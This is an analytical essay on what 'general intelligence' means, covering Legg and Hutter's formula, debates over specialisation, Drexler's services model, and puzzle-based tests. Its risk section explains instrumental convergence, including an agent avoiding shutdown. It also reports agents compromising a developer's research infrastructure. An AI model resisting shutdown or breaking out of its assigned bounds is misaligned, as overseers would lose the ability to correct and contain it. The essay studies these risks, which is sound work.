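If equal weights make all methods equal, the obvious remedy is to use unequal ones. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" a few years earlier, and Marcus Hutter did this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

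Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The agent, π (pi), is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons. The environment, μ (mu), responds to each action with an observation and a reward, much as a game does. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, and Legg and Hutter include only environments where this total can't exceed 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ (upsilon), is the sum (Σ) of 2^(−K(μ)) times V(π, μ) over every environment a computer could simulate.

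Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has about a millionth. Suppose, for illustration, that only three environments existed, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. An agent that earned the full reward in only the simplest one would score 1/8, or 0.125. An agent that earned the full reward in only the other two would score 1/32 + 1/1,024, or about 0.032. The first agent would count as nearly four times as intelligent as the second, even though it could cope with fewer environments.

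Generality in this sense is a weighted sum over an infinite list of environments. The weights add up to no more than 1, so a finite number of environments account for almost all of the total. An agent could fail in every other environment with almost no effect on its score.

Legg and Hutter defend the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers but gives 58 next, which an intelligence test would mark wrong.

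One of their examples is an environment that punishes good sense. A questioner points to twenty ten-dollar notes one at a time and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for a yes and nothing for a no. After a dozen notes, any intelligent player says yes every time. On the thirteenth, the questioner shoots a player who says yes. A player who wasn't intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive. If all environments are weighted equally, this game counts as much as the version without the gun. In Legg and Hutter's sum it should count for less, because a rule with an exception at the thirteenth note takes more bits to describe.

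The weights don't reflect how hard or how important a problem is. An environment can be extremely intricate and still give the full reward whatever the agent does. A medical problem and a pointless game of the same complexity get the same weight. No one can calculate a score exactly, either, because no program can calculate K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that this makes it difficult to build a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

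### The choice of reference machine

A more serious problem is that K depends on the reference machine, since a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. *Universal Intelligence* treats this as minor because any general-purpose machine can imitate any other by running a translator program first. Changing machines therefore adds at most the translator's length to K, and Legg and Hutter expected that length to be small for reasonable machines. But K is an exponent in their formula, so a translator of only 20 bits could change a weight by a factor of about a million.

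*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of reference machine can distort scores on Hutter's own measure. For any behaviour that a program could carry out, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that acts normally as long as the agent sticks to that behaviour but gives no more reward once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call the state without reward "hell". On a suitably odd reference machine, this environment has a very short program and therefore nearly all the weight, so an agent that does nothing scores as close to the maximum as you like.

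The trick also works against AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which gets the highest possible score when it and the test use the same reference machine. If the test uses a badly chosen machine instead, AIXI can score close to 0 while another agent scores close to 1.

Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, but nobody has defined a natural one. One could require a short translator between the proposed machine and a standard one, but somebody would have to choose the standard. The requirement would also give little protection. By their figures, a rigged machine may need only ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs, and an AIXI using it would still follow the prescribed behaviour until its expected reward fell below about a thousandth of the maximum.

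They conclude that the score is entirely subjective. That seems right, since a translator between two ordinary programming languages can easily be thousands of bits long, which leaves room for enormous disagreement even without any rigging. The formula still improves on the no-free-lunch average because its weights are explicit. Anyone can ask why some environments should count more than others, although the formula provides no way to settle that question.

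### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI argued publicly about this question. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, had said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that the phrase really means human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. He said people are under the illusion that their intelligence is general. His example was chess, which people play worse than machines because they don't have enough memory to explore all the possible lines of play.

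Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted the practical lesson of no free lunch, that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it is learning. But he called brains "extremely general" and argued that they and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any step-by-step calculation given enough time and memory. He concluded that they could, in principle, learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also said it was amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess.

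The Turing-machine argument proves too little, because a laptop is also approximately a Turing machine and isn't intelligent on its own. Being able to run any program is different from being able to find the right one, and Hassabis's condition of "enough" time and data obscures that difference. Hassabis's point about chess is much better. LeCun's example is about how well people play, but the dispute was about breadth. A species that can take up chess, play it passably and then build a machine that plays it superbly shows considerable breadth.

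### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

LeCun's side of the argument appears at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which he co-wrote with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. The paper takes five numbered positions.

Goldfeder and colleagues begin by arguing that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. Evolution shaped people for the tasks that mattered to survival, and people adapt well within that range and poorly outside it. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly hard. Bats and dolphins navigate by echolocation, which people can't do at a high level. Goldfeder and colleagues think people overlook these limits because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

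From this they infer their second position, that an intelligence doesn't have to be general to be extremely useful, since people are useful. Their third is that neither industry nor academia agrees on what AGI means, which the confusion over GPT-6 Astra supports. Their fourth position is that the existing definitions are inadequate, judged by feasibility, consistency and whether progress towards them can be measured. They argue that Legg and Hutter's goal is not feasible because no finite system could do well in all computable environments, and that the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is inconsistent because it calls human abilities general. They list OpenAI's charter definition twice, attributed to different authors, and reject it for a different reason each time.

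Their replacement, position five, is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which could adapt to outdo people at any task people can do and to perform useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. They recommend self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and world models, which let it simulate the results of its actions. They note that their definition is closest to François Chollet's, though they object to his use of "general" for human adaptability.

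They also reply to Hassabis that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, which they don't think is obvious, real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". This is true but matters less than it seems to, because nearly all the problems outside the sliver are like the shuffled landscapes, with no pattern to learn and no reason for anyone to care. Being unable to memorise a trillion random digits doesn't show that a person's intelligence is narrow. The echolocation example is stronger because it concerns a real ability in the world people live in.

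Their case for specialisation also has a weak step. They argue that with finite energy and infinitely many tasks, the energy left for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on fewer tasks should win. That would follow if every task had to be learned separately, but tasks overlap, and someone who learns algebra has already learned part of what physics requires. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, and can hurt when they compete for the same capacity. We need experiments to find out which effect is larger for a given set of tasks, because a theorem about all possible problems won't settle it. AlphaFold, their favourite example, shows that a system built to predict the shapes of proteins can do it very well, but not that a broader system never could.

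SAI also doesn't seem like a modest alternative to AGI. A system that could learn to beat people at any task people can do would go well beyond many people's idea of AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues would answer that SAI only has to be able to learn each task, not master all of them at once, which is a real difference. But how fast a system learns depends on the task. It may learn card games in minutes and take years to learn plumbing, so anyone who wants a single figure for its speed must choose which tasks to time. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the choice to tasks with "utility", a term they acknowledge they haven't defined.

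### Generality relative to a set of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines AGI only relative to a specified family of tasks, a distribution (how often each task comes up), a measure of performance, and a budget of computing time, memory and other resources. An AGI must satisfy nine conditions. The simplest, breadth, requires the agent to reach a set score on a task drawn at random with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate. Other conditions include adapting quickly to a new task, benefiting from experience with earlier ones, and judging accurately how likely it is to succeed.

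Majumdar's central theorem is that an agent can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof takes a task the agent does well and a task it does badly, puts each in a world where it is the only task, and sets the pass marks between the agent's two scores. This shows less than the theorem's wording suggests. In a world where chess is the only task, Deep Blue would meet the breadth condition, which Majumdar included to exclude skill in a single domain. And since the definition of AGI already includes the distribution, it is not very surprising that changing the distribution can change whether an agent qualifies.

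Some of the other results are weaker than Majumdar makes them sound. Majumdar claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can stop an agent from counting as AGI, but the proof needs a change larger than δ. Suppose the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and the agent fails on 2%. The agent would lose its status only if tasks it can't do replaced about 3% of the mix, so only an agent already at the limit is as fragile as Majumdar says. A theorem against universal robustness has a clear error in its last step, and holds only if the tolerated failure rate is zero.

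Majumdar also argues that no program could inspect the code of any agent and always decide correctly whether it is AGI, and that self-improving AI therefore can't certify its own generality. The argument rests on Rice's theorem, which rules out such a program for every non-trivial question about what programs compute. One could still test a particular agent by running it on a finite list of tasks with a time limit.

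The most useful of the theorems applies when you don't know which distribution of tasks an agent will face. The highest average score you can guarantee is then its score on its worst task, because it might face only that task. So an agent with even one weakness it can't overcome can't claim to be general across all tasks. Every person would fail that test, and so would any machine anyone is likely to build.

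Majumdar concludes that claims of AGI without a stated distribution are undefined, not false, and that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are "category errors". This criticism is fair when someone announces only that AGI has come or will come by 2030. Forecasters can avoid it by specifying which tasks they mean, how good the results must be and at what cost.

### The sense that survives

"General" can still describe breadth over a stated range of tasks, within stated limits of time and money. A general practitioner treats a wide range of complaints, and the title isn't misleading just because the doctor can't do brain surgery. The human range of tasks is a sensible choice for AI, since people care about those tasks and already know that one kind of mind can learn them. LeCun and his co-authors are right that it is only one choice among many and that useful work lies outside it, but wrong to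 treat this as a contradiction in the word, because "general" has never had to mean "universal".

Some comparisons don't need an agreed range. If one system passes every test that another passes, and some others, it is at least as broad under any weighting of those tests. Majumdar's framework allows for this, although Majumdar doesn't discuss it. But real systems can seldom be ranked this way. GPT-5 is better than many adults at mathematics and worse than nearly all of them at storing memories, so neither is broader under every weighting.

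## Are AI developers building one general system?

Developers build ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in stages, and only the first stage is general in any simple sense. Each sounds like one machine because it has one name.

### How developers put current systems together

In the first stage, developers produce a base model by training one very large network to predict text from a huge range of sources, so the same parameters hold French grammar, tax law and the rules of programming languages. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach from 2019 to 2024. Researchers kept the transformer, a network design from 2017, and got better results by adding data and computing power. A base model will respond to almost any task, but it performs poorly on problems unlike those in its training data.

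Developers then train the model to reason. In 2022 researchers found that language models did better on hard problems if they wrote out the intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. In training, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and the developers adjust the parameters so that the reasoning behind the correct answers becomes more likely. This works best when a program can check the answer exactly, such as a sum with a known result or code that has to pass a set of tests. A model can also invent new problems of the same type, solve them and discard the failures. ARC Prize says this loop can run to millions of tasks.

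A harness lets the trained model act. Coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code allow a model to open files, run programs, read the error messages and try again. A harness can also improve a model's results without changing its parameters. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes one, written by the company Poetiq, that made Google's Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers. The model's score on the second set of ARC puzzles rose from 31% to 54%, and the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle.

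People also run many copies of a model at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers hand tasks to agents, which are models that work through a harness with some independence. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The agents together ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, whereas before June they had run for less time than people worked. A growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once, and an agent can start subagents to handle parts of its task.

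A model's parameters are one general system, since the same file of numbers can help to draft a lease and debug a database. In use, though, the model runs as a collection of separate copies. Each copy gets its own instructions and tools, and learns nothing from the others unless the surrounding software passes notes between them. The copies are like employees who all had the same education but work separately.

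Chollet and colleagues expect developers to move general methods of checking and revising answers behind the interfaces of commercial services. A product that looks like one model could then contain a good deal of ordinary software that calls the model many times, and customers may not be able to tell.

### What the developers say they are building

*Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) restates OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) lists three more specific working goals: to build an automated AI researcher, accelerate the economy, and give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI".

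"AGI" has two meanings in that short list. A personal AGI is a product, and there would be billions of them. But AGI is a one-time event in the phrase "the post-AGI world", which appears in the item about the automated researcher. Altman and Pachocki also write that "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want". That is compatible with the charter's goal of outperforming people at most valuable work, because people could keep jobs that machines are able to do, but it's hard to see why employers would choose that.

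Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes a different goal. In it, AGI means matching human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence means going far beyond that. But the superintelligence Microsoft wants consists of systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", and the company rejects an "unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". Microsoft is therefore aiming for systems that perform better than AGI on a narrower range of tasks. Anthropic describes its mission in terms of a safe transition through "transformative AI", without using the word "general".

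Some smaller developers reject the goal of a single general system. The start-up Noeri, quoted in Clark's newsletter on AI research, wants "many small, specialized intelligences", each suited to a place, a people or a problem. Noeri says its research showed that a small model directing a team of other models and tools can outperform the leading models. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, Marcus writes that AGI could change the world but is probably the wrong goal for now. He recommends that the industry focus instead on tools engineered for particular problems.

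No company commits in these documents to building one machine that does everything. The documents are weak evidence of what the companies will build, since a mission statement is partly advertising, and "a personal AGI" is a more attractive product than a share in somebody else's. But saying that the leading developers are all "building AGI" ignores differences that the developers themselves have written down.

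### Drexler's alternative

A few weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-2, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, described a way to get general ability without a general agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) calls it Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document. People combine services to do bigger jobs, and some services coordinate others. Developing new services is itself a service, so the collection can keep growing until it covers nearly everything people want done. In a talk with the same title (EA Global, 2018), Drexler said that "comprehensive" plays the role in CAIS that "general" plays in AGI.

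Drexler argues that the collection will improve because advances in AI will gradually automate human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do. Each improvement will then speed up the next. The improvement happens in the research process as a whole, much as better tools help engineers make better tools, so his account does not require the self-rewriting machine that older accounts of runaway progress imagined.

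Drexler's main example of why great knowledge need not bring great ambitions is translation. A superhuman translator would benefit from knowing chemistry, psychology and history, because people write about all of them, but its job is still to turn one text into another. If developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, the optimisation tends to remove any computation that doesn't serve the translation. Drexler also separates learning from competence. People learn on the job, but developers can train a system in one place, test it as much as they like, and deploy a fixed version elsewhere. He concludes that "AGI agents offer no compelling value", since a set of services could do the same work with less risk.

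Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed the model with Drexler several times before publishing *Comments on CAIS* (Ngo, 2019). In it, he agreed that services would probably replace people in most mentally difficult jobs well before anybody built a single superhuman system, but he doubted that services would stay ahead after that. He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, and that weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified system.

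One of his examples was his own essay, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote, and draw on a lot of background knowledge. He couldn't see how to divide that work between a service for understanding ideas and a service for writing essays. He argued that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so if many services needed similar faculties, it would be more efficient to merge them. He added that systems trained as a whole were already outperforming systems whose parts people had designed separately. Nate Soares, another safety researcher, told Drexler more bluntly in an online exchange that splitting the system into services either loses what is essential to intelligence or gains nothing.

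Ngo was right about how developers would train AI. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after the report, says the report neglected foundation models, which are broadly trained models that developers adapt to many uses. The essay's author had understood the report to mean that companies would train a new model for each task in the economy, though Drexler may not have meant that. The outcome was close to the merger Ngo described. Chatbots now do translation, the prime example of a separate service, along with many other tasks.

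Drexler's predictions about how people would use AI were more accurate. Drexler (2026) points out in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that systems made of many components have become dominant, that developers still train models and then deploy them frozen, and that so-called agentic software mostly carries out assigned tasks. He writes, "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity." The automation of AI research has also gone as he predicted. At OpenAI, agents write code, monitor training runs and fix infrastructure for people who still set the priorities.

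In Drexler's original examples, however, the service itself was limited, whereas in 2026 often only the assignment is. A program that can only translate will not break into a server, but a general model asked only to translate might have the skill to, so its safety depends on its training and on the harness. In July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Giving those agents limited tasks was evidently not enough to keep them within bounds, which is the difficulty with powerful services that Ngo had in mind.

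Ngo also predicted that companies would remove people from the process to save time. He reasoned that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice. OpenAI has not reached that stage. Of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents produced. People are still involved because they improve the work, so it remains unclear what will happen once they no longer do. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* lists when people might still want agents as one of the questions that Drexler's recent work leaves underexplored.

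### Which arguments about risk need a general agent

Alignment theory is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. The phrase "general AI" matters there because it suggests one entity with broad abilities and purposes of its own. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objects to treating AI as "akin to a separate species". Only some of the well-known arguments about AI's dangers depend on something like that entity, so it is a mistake to accept or dismiss them all together.

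The best-known argument that depends on it is instrumental convergence. Gathering resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any open-ended goal, so an agent with such a goal has reasons to do both. Suppose a company tells an agent to maximise the company's profits for ever. The agent can't earn anything once it is off, so it has a reason to avoid being shut down, even though nobody told it to value its own survival.

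The argument assumes that the agent keeps pursuing its goal over a long period, and that no amount of success is enough. It also assumes that the agent has broad abilities, because resisting a shutdown might take skill with computers, money and people. Deep Blue pursued its goal of winning at chess extremely well, but it could only choose chess moves, which could not have stopped an engineer from unplugging it.

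Drexler accepts the argument where its conditions hold, but denies that high ability is enough to create them. Animals that didn't preserve themselves left no descendants, so every intelligence people have known has had a drive to survive. Developers instead select models for how well they do tasks, and a task with a deadline and a budget gives no reason to gather unlimited resources. Ngo replies that a person or system has to combine the services when a new kind of task arises. That overseer would need broad knowledge and long-term plans, and if it had its own goals, it could use every other service to pursue them. Drexler could split the overseer into services too, but the dispute would then be about whether the split version could compete with a unified one. Nobody can settle that yet because AI agents still do so little planning.

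On 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined Astra to research environments with higher security because preliminary evidence suggested that it might have critical cyberattack abilities. A model that can break into hospital networks is dangerous even if it is bad at everyday planning, since a criminal can supply the goal and do the rest of the planning. The reason to worry about this therefore doesn't depend on whether AGI is possible or how soon it might arrive.

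The restriction on Astra also shows why it would be awkward to aim a safety rule at "the AGI". In the following week, OpenAI used 59% less computing power for one kind of training on Astra-class models, but its other models received extra computing power equal to about 85% of that decline, apparently because researchers had found other uses for the chips.

AI research falls between these cases. The feedback loop requires skill in only one field, and Altman and Pachocki expect it to determine the pace of progress within a few years. But people usually fear or hope that the loop will produce a system that is superhuman at everything, which is a further claim. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) denies that automating AI research is sufficient for superintelligence in every domain. The title alludes to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make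 it their target. If automated researchers improved each model against a set of scores, the resulting model could be superb at whatever the scores measured but ordinary at other tasks.

Even a system with such uneven skills would probably have some alarming ones, such as hacking, because success at hacking is easy to score. An automated researcher might also discover what general agents still lack. Drexler himself warned that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to build, so a system that excelled only at AI research could still lead to the broad agent that the other arguments assume.

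### Why ability is uneven

Current systems are already uneven in their abilities, which researchers call jaggedness. GPT-5, for example, gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. Chollet and colleagues find the usual phrase, "jagged intelligence", imprecise and offer an explanation instead. They say today's reasoning systems can reliably automate a task when the base model's training covered enough of the field and the field provides a way to check the answers. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions.

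ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* calls this dependence strange because, it argues, human reasoning is not bound by knowledge of a field. That overstates the contrast, since a good tax lawyer can be bad at reasoning about soil chemistry. A safer claim is that people need far less material before they can start reasoning about a new field.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test with better models. Epoch AI's finding in November that no recent model met its standard for staff on any task from its own work also suggests such a gap.

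Other evidence fits the two conditions less well. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 the leading systems scored below 1% on ARC Prize's games, which avoid language and cultural knowledge. Six months later Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness. Developers can train on similar games because a game is either won or lost, but general knowledge from text can't have helped much. The freelance projects that Fable 5 completed are a different problem for the theory, because no program can check whether a client would accept a design. At OpenAI, agents have become so good at fixing the company's private research infrastructure that one team stopped holding help sessions for researchers. The agents can check whether a repair works, but a base model is unlikely to have read much about that infrastructure.

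In January, Chollet and colleagues also wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were "firmly within the realm of science fiction". In April, *ARC-AGI-3* still described such machines as well out of reach. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, completed by September, makes both remarks look premature. The proof doesn't count against the two conditions, because no field has more exact checks than mathematics.

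GPT-5 scored zero for memory because developers freeze the parameters after training, so anything the model picks up later has to be stored in notes outside them. A lack of feedback can't be the cause, since it is easy to check whether a system remembers someone's name a week later. Jaggedness therefore has at least two sources, lack of feedback and frozen parameters, and training on more checkable problems would reduce only the first.

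Both ARC Prize papers add that companies can extend what AI can do by paying for data and for ways to check answers. The two conditions are therefore more useful for predicting which jobs AI will master next than for identifying jobs it will never master. They also explain how a system could handle more kinds of work every year without getting any better at work nobody had prepared it for. The ability to do such unprepared work is the part of generality that puzzles are supposed to test.

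### More specific terms

"Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term doesn't specify what kind of machine causes the change, so Drexler's services could be transformative without any general agent. Kapoor and colleagues also call AI transformative, but they expect human and organisational change to determine how fast the transformation happens. A forecast of transformative AI is therefore partly a forecast about hospitals, regulators and managers, and a very capable system could exist for years before the forecast came true.

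"Automated AI researcher" describes skill in one occupation, which is all the feedback loop requires. OpenAI also set an easier, earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own measurements, OpenAI reached that goal in September 2026, and it aims to have the full researcher by March 2028. The intern goal is specific enough for outsiders to argue about whether OpenAI met it. The later goal is vaguer, since Altman and Pachocki speak only of AI doing "a significant fraction" of the company's research alongside its staff, which could mean a fifth or nearly all of it.

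Shane Legg's "Minimal AGI" keeps the idea of breadth but lowers the standard. A system qualifies if it can do the kinds of mental task that people can typically do, even if it can't match Einstein. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead raises the standard and measures how fast a system learns. Legg's term suits questions about whether AI could stand in for an ordinary colleague. A system has to manage all of these typical tasks, so one with uneven abilities can fail on something trivial. If Toby Walsh is right that an eight-year-old can do simple things that Astra can't, and those things are mental tasks, then Astra isn't a minimal AGI, even if it can check many proofs.

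## Why would solving puzzles count as evidence of generality?

In the 1950s, researchers first tried to write one program that could solve every kind of puzzle. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had already built the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs in elementary logic. According to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), it soon proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. In 1957 the three began the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which used the same method but was not restricted to logic. O'Reilly's *GPS*, a chapter from Peter Norvig's textbook on AI programming, describes the goal as a single program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description of it. Simon announced that "there are now in the world machines that think".

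### How GPS solved a puzzle

GPS used means-ends analysis. *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming* (2026) quotes Simon's 1963 summary of it. The program compares the present situation with the desired one and finds a difference. It then looks for an operator (a permitted action) relevant to that difference and applies it if it can. If something prevents this, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal and the process starts again.

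Somebody has to describe a problem before GPS can solve it. UT Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* lists what the program needs: the possible states, the operators that change them, a start, a goal, a procedure for identifying differences, and a "table of connections" that links each difference to the operators likely to reduce it.

The Tower of Hanoi is a good puzzle to try this on. It has three pegs and a stack of discs on the left one, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the right peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Anderson (1993) uses the three-disc version to explain Newell and Simon's analysis of problem solving, which by then had framed psychologists' research on the subject for two decades.

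GPS starts with the large disc, which is on the left peg and should be on the right. The relevant operator moves it there, but the medium and small discs are on top of it, so GPS sets a new goal of getting those two onto the middle peg. The medium disc can't move because the small one is on top of it, so GPS adds another goal, to put the small disc on the right peg. Nothing prevents that, and GPS makes its first move. The medium disc can then go to the middle peg and the small disc on top of it, which frees the large disc to go to the right. The remaining difference is that the medium disc is on the middle peg. The small disc moves to the left peg, the medium disc to the right, and the small disc follows it. The solution takes seven moves, the fewest possible.

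Nobody gave GPS this sequence. A programmer could use GPS to solve a problem that the programmer didn't know how to solve, which was a real advance. But somebody had to specify that the largest disc matters most and that GPS should deal with it first, which is a large part of the answer to the Tower of Hanoi.

### Eleven tasks and a misleading name

How to describe problems to the program became a research topic of its own. George Ernst and Newell took it up in a 1967 conference paper, *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*. Their 1969 book, *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*, covered eleven kinds of task. Six were traditional puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, getting missionaries and cannibals across a river, getting a father and his sons across a river, measuring out water with jugs, turning over three coins, and the bridges of Königsberg. The other five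 were getting a monkey to some bananas, continuing a series of letters, integrating mathematical expressions, proving theorems in logic, and parsing sentences.

One program handled that whole range, which is far wider than Deep Blue's, but Ernst and Newell had to supply a new description for every task. The method also had trouble when goals interfered with each other. C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* notes that Norvig gives several reasons why GPS was less general than it looked, including the Sussman anomaly. Suppose block C sits on block A, with block B beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A program that works on one part of the goal at a time might take C off A and put A on B, then have to move A again before it can put B on C. If it starts by putting B on C, A is stuck under both other blocks.

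The AI researcher Drew McDermott criticised the name in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). He wrote that "GPS" was by then a colourless term for "a particularly stupid program to solve puzzles", but that the full name, "General Problem Solver", had caused a lot of needless excitement. He proposed "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead, which is accurate because GPS uses particular differences between states to guide its search through a network of possible moves.

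The passage is part of a wider complaint about what McDermott called "wishful mnemonics". Paine (2009), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a blog post about the essay, explains these as names that describe what a programmer would like code to do, when it does something more modest. A programmer who calls a routine UNDERSTAND may start to believe that it understands. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) applies the complaint to benchmarks named after the skills that researchers hope they test, such as reading comprehension. The same warning applies to the puzzles in ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, because the name doesn't establish that solving them takes either abstraction or reasoning.

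### The argument from puzzles

The failure of GPS to live up to its name doesn't mean that puzzles are useless as evidence. The argument for using them has conditions, and GPS didn't meet them all. It goes roughly like this:

1. The puzzles are new to the system and to the people who built it.
2. They are varied, so no single trick solves them all.
3. They need little special knowledge.
4. Nobody could have prepared a method for solving them in advance.
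5. A system that solves most of them must therefore have worked out the methods itself, which shows that it can handle the unfamiliar.

Treating a high puzzle score as evidence of generality is an inference to the best explanation, so it is only as strong as the case against other explanations. Memorization explains the score just as well if the puzzles have leaked, and so does a single good trick if the puzzles are all alike. The puzzles should also require little specialist knowledge, because a puzzle about Roman emperors would mostly measure how much Roman history the system had learned.

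Ernst and Newell's tasks were varied, and most needed little special knowledge. But the researchers knew what the tasks were and wrote a description for each one, so success could show at most that GPS could solve tasks after people had described them for it. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018) says early AI programs in general tended to fail on cases their programmers hadn't anticipated.

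Forbidding all preparation would be too strict. The no-free-lunch results imply that every learner needs some built-in assumptions, and people bring many to a puzzle. The argument has to exclude preparation for these particular puzzles but allow preparation for puzzles in general, and the boundary between the two isn't obvious.

General puzzle solving would show that a system can handle unfamiliar puzzles, but we would need separate evidence that it can handle unfamiliar work. A puzzle has a definite goal and a checkable answer, and a lot of unfamiliar work has neither.

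### Why chess failed as a test

Chess was once the most promising test of generality. AI has advanced largely by tackling one task after another, as Newell observed in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (1983), and game playing was one of the main tasks. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) quotes a 1973 paper in which Newell listed what chess involves: search, perception, memory, planning, means-ends analysis and several kinds of learning. A machine that played well seemed certain to need most of these.

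Deep Blue needed very few of the general abilities on Newell's list, and its builders learned little that they could use beyond similar board games. Chollet explains the mistake well. Newell's list was correct for people, and anyone with those abilities can use them to play chess, but chess doesn't require them because a computer can instead search on a scale that people can't.

Being good at chess is better evidence of general ability in a person than in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it and can presumably use the same ability to learn other things. The people who built Deep Blue did most of the learning for it.

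Chess also fails nearly every condition in the argument from puzzles. It is a single game with fixed rules, players have published analysis of it for centuries, and IBM's engineers had years to prepare. Intelligence tests are more varied, but developers can prepare for them too. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogies of the kind found in these tests. A developer who knows the type of question in advance can work out a general solution and write it into the program, so the test measures the developer's ability rather than the program's.

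Some people think critics of AI just keep changing the test for intelligence. The writer Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever a computer managed something new, such as playing good checkers, critics said it wasn't thinking. Chollet replies that this confuses the process of intelligence with its product. Making a chess program took intelligence, but it was the programmers' intelligence. He concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks, so the test has to be a test of learning. This seems right, though it would be more convincing if critics always said in advance which test they would accept.

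### Buying skill

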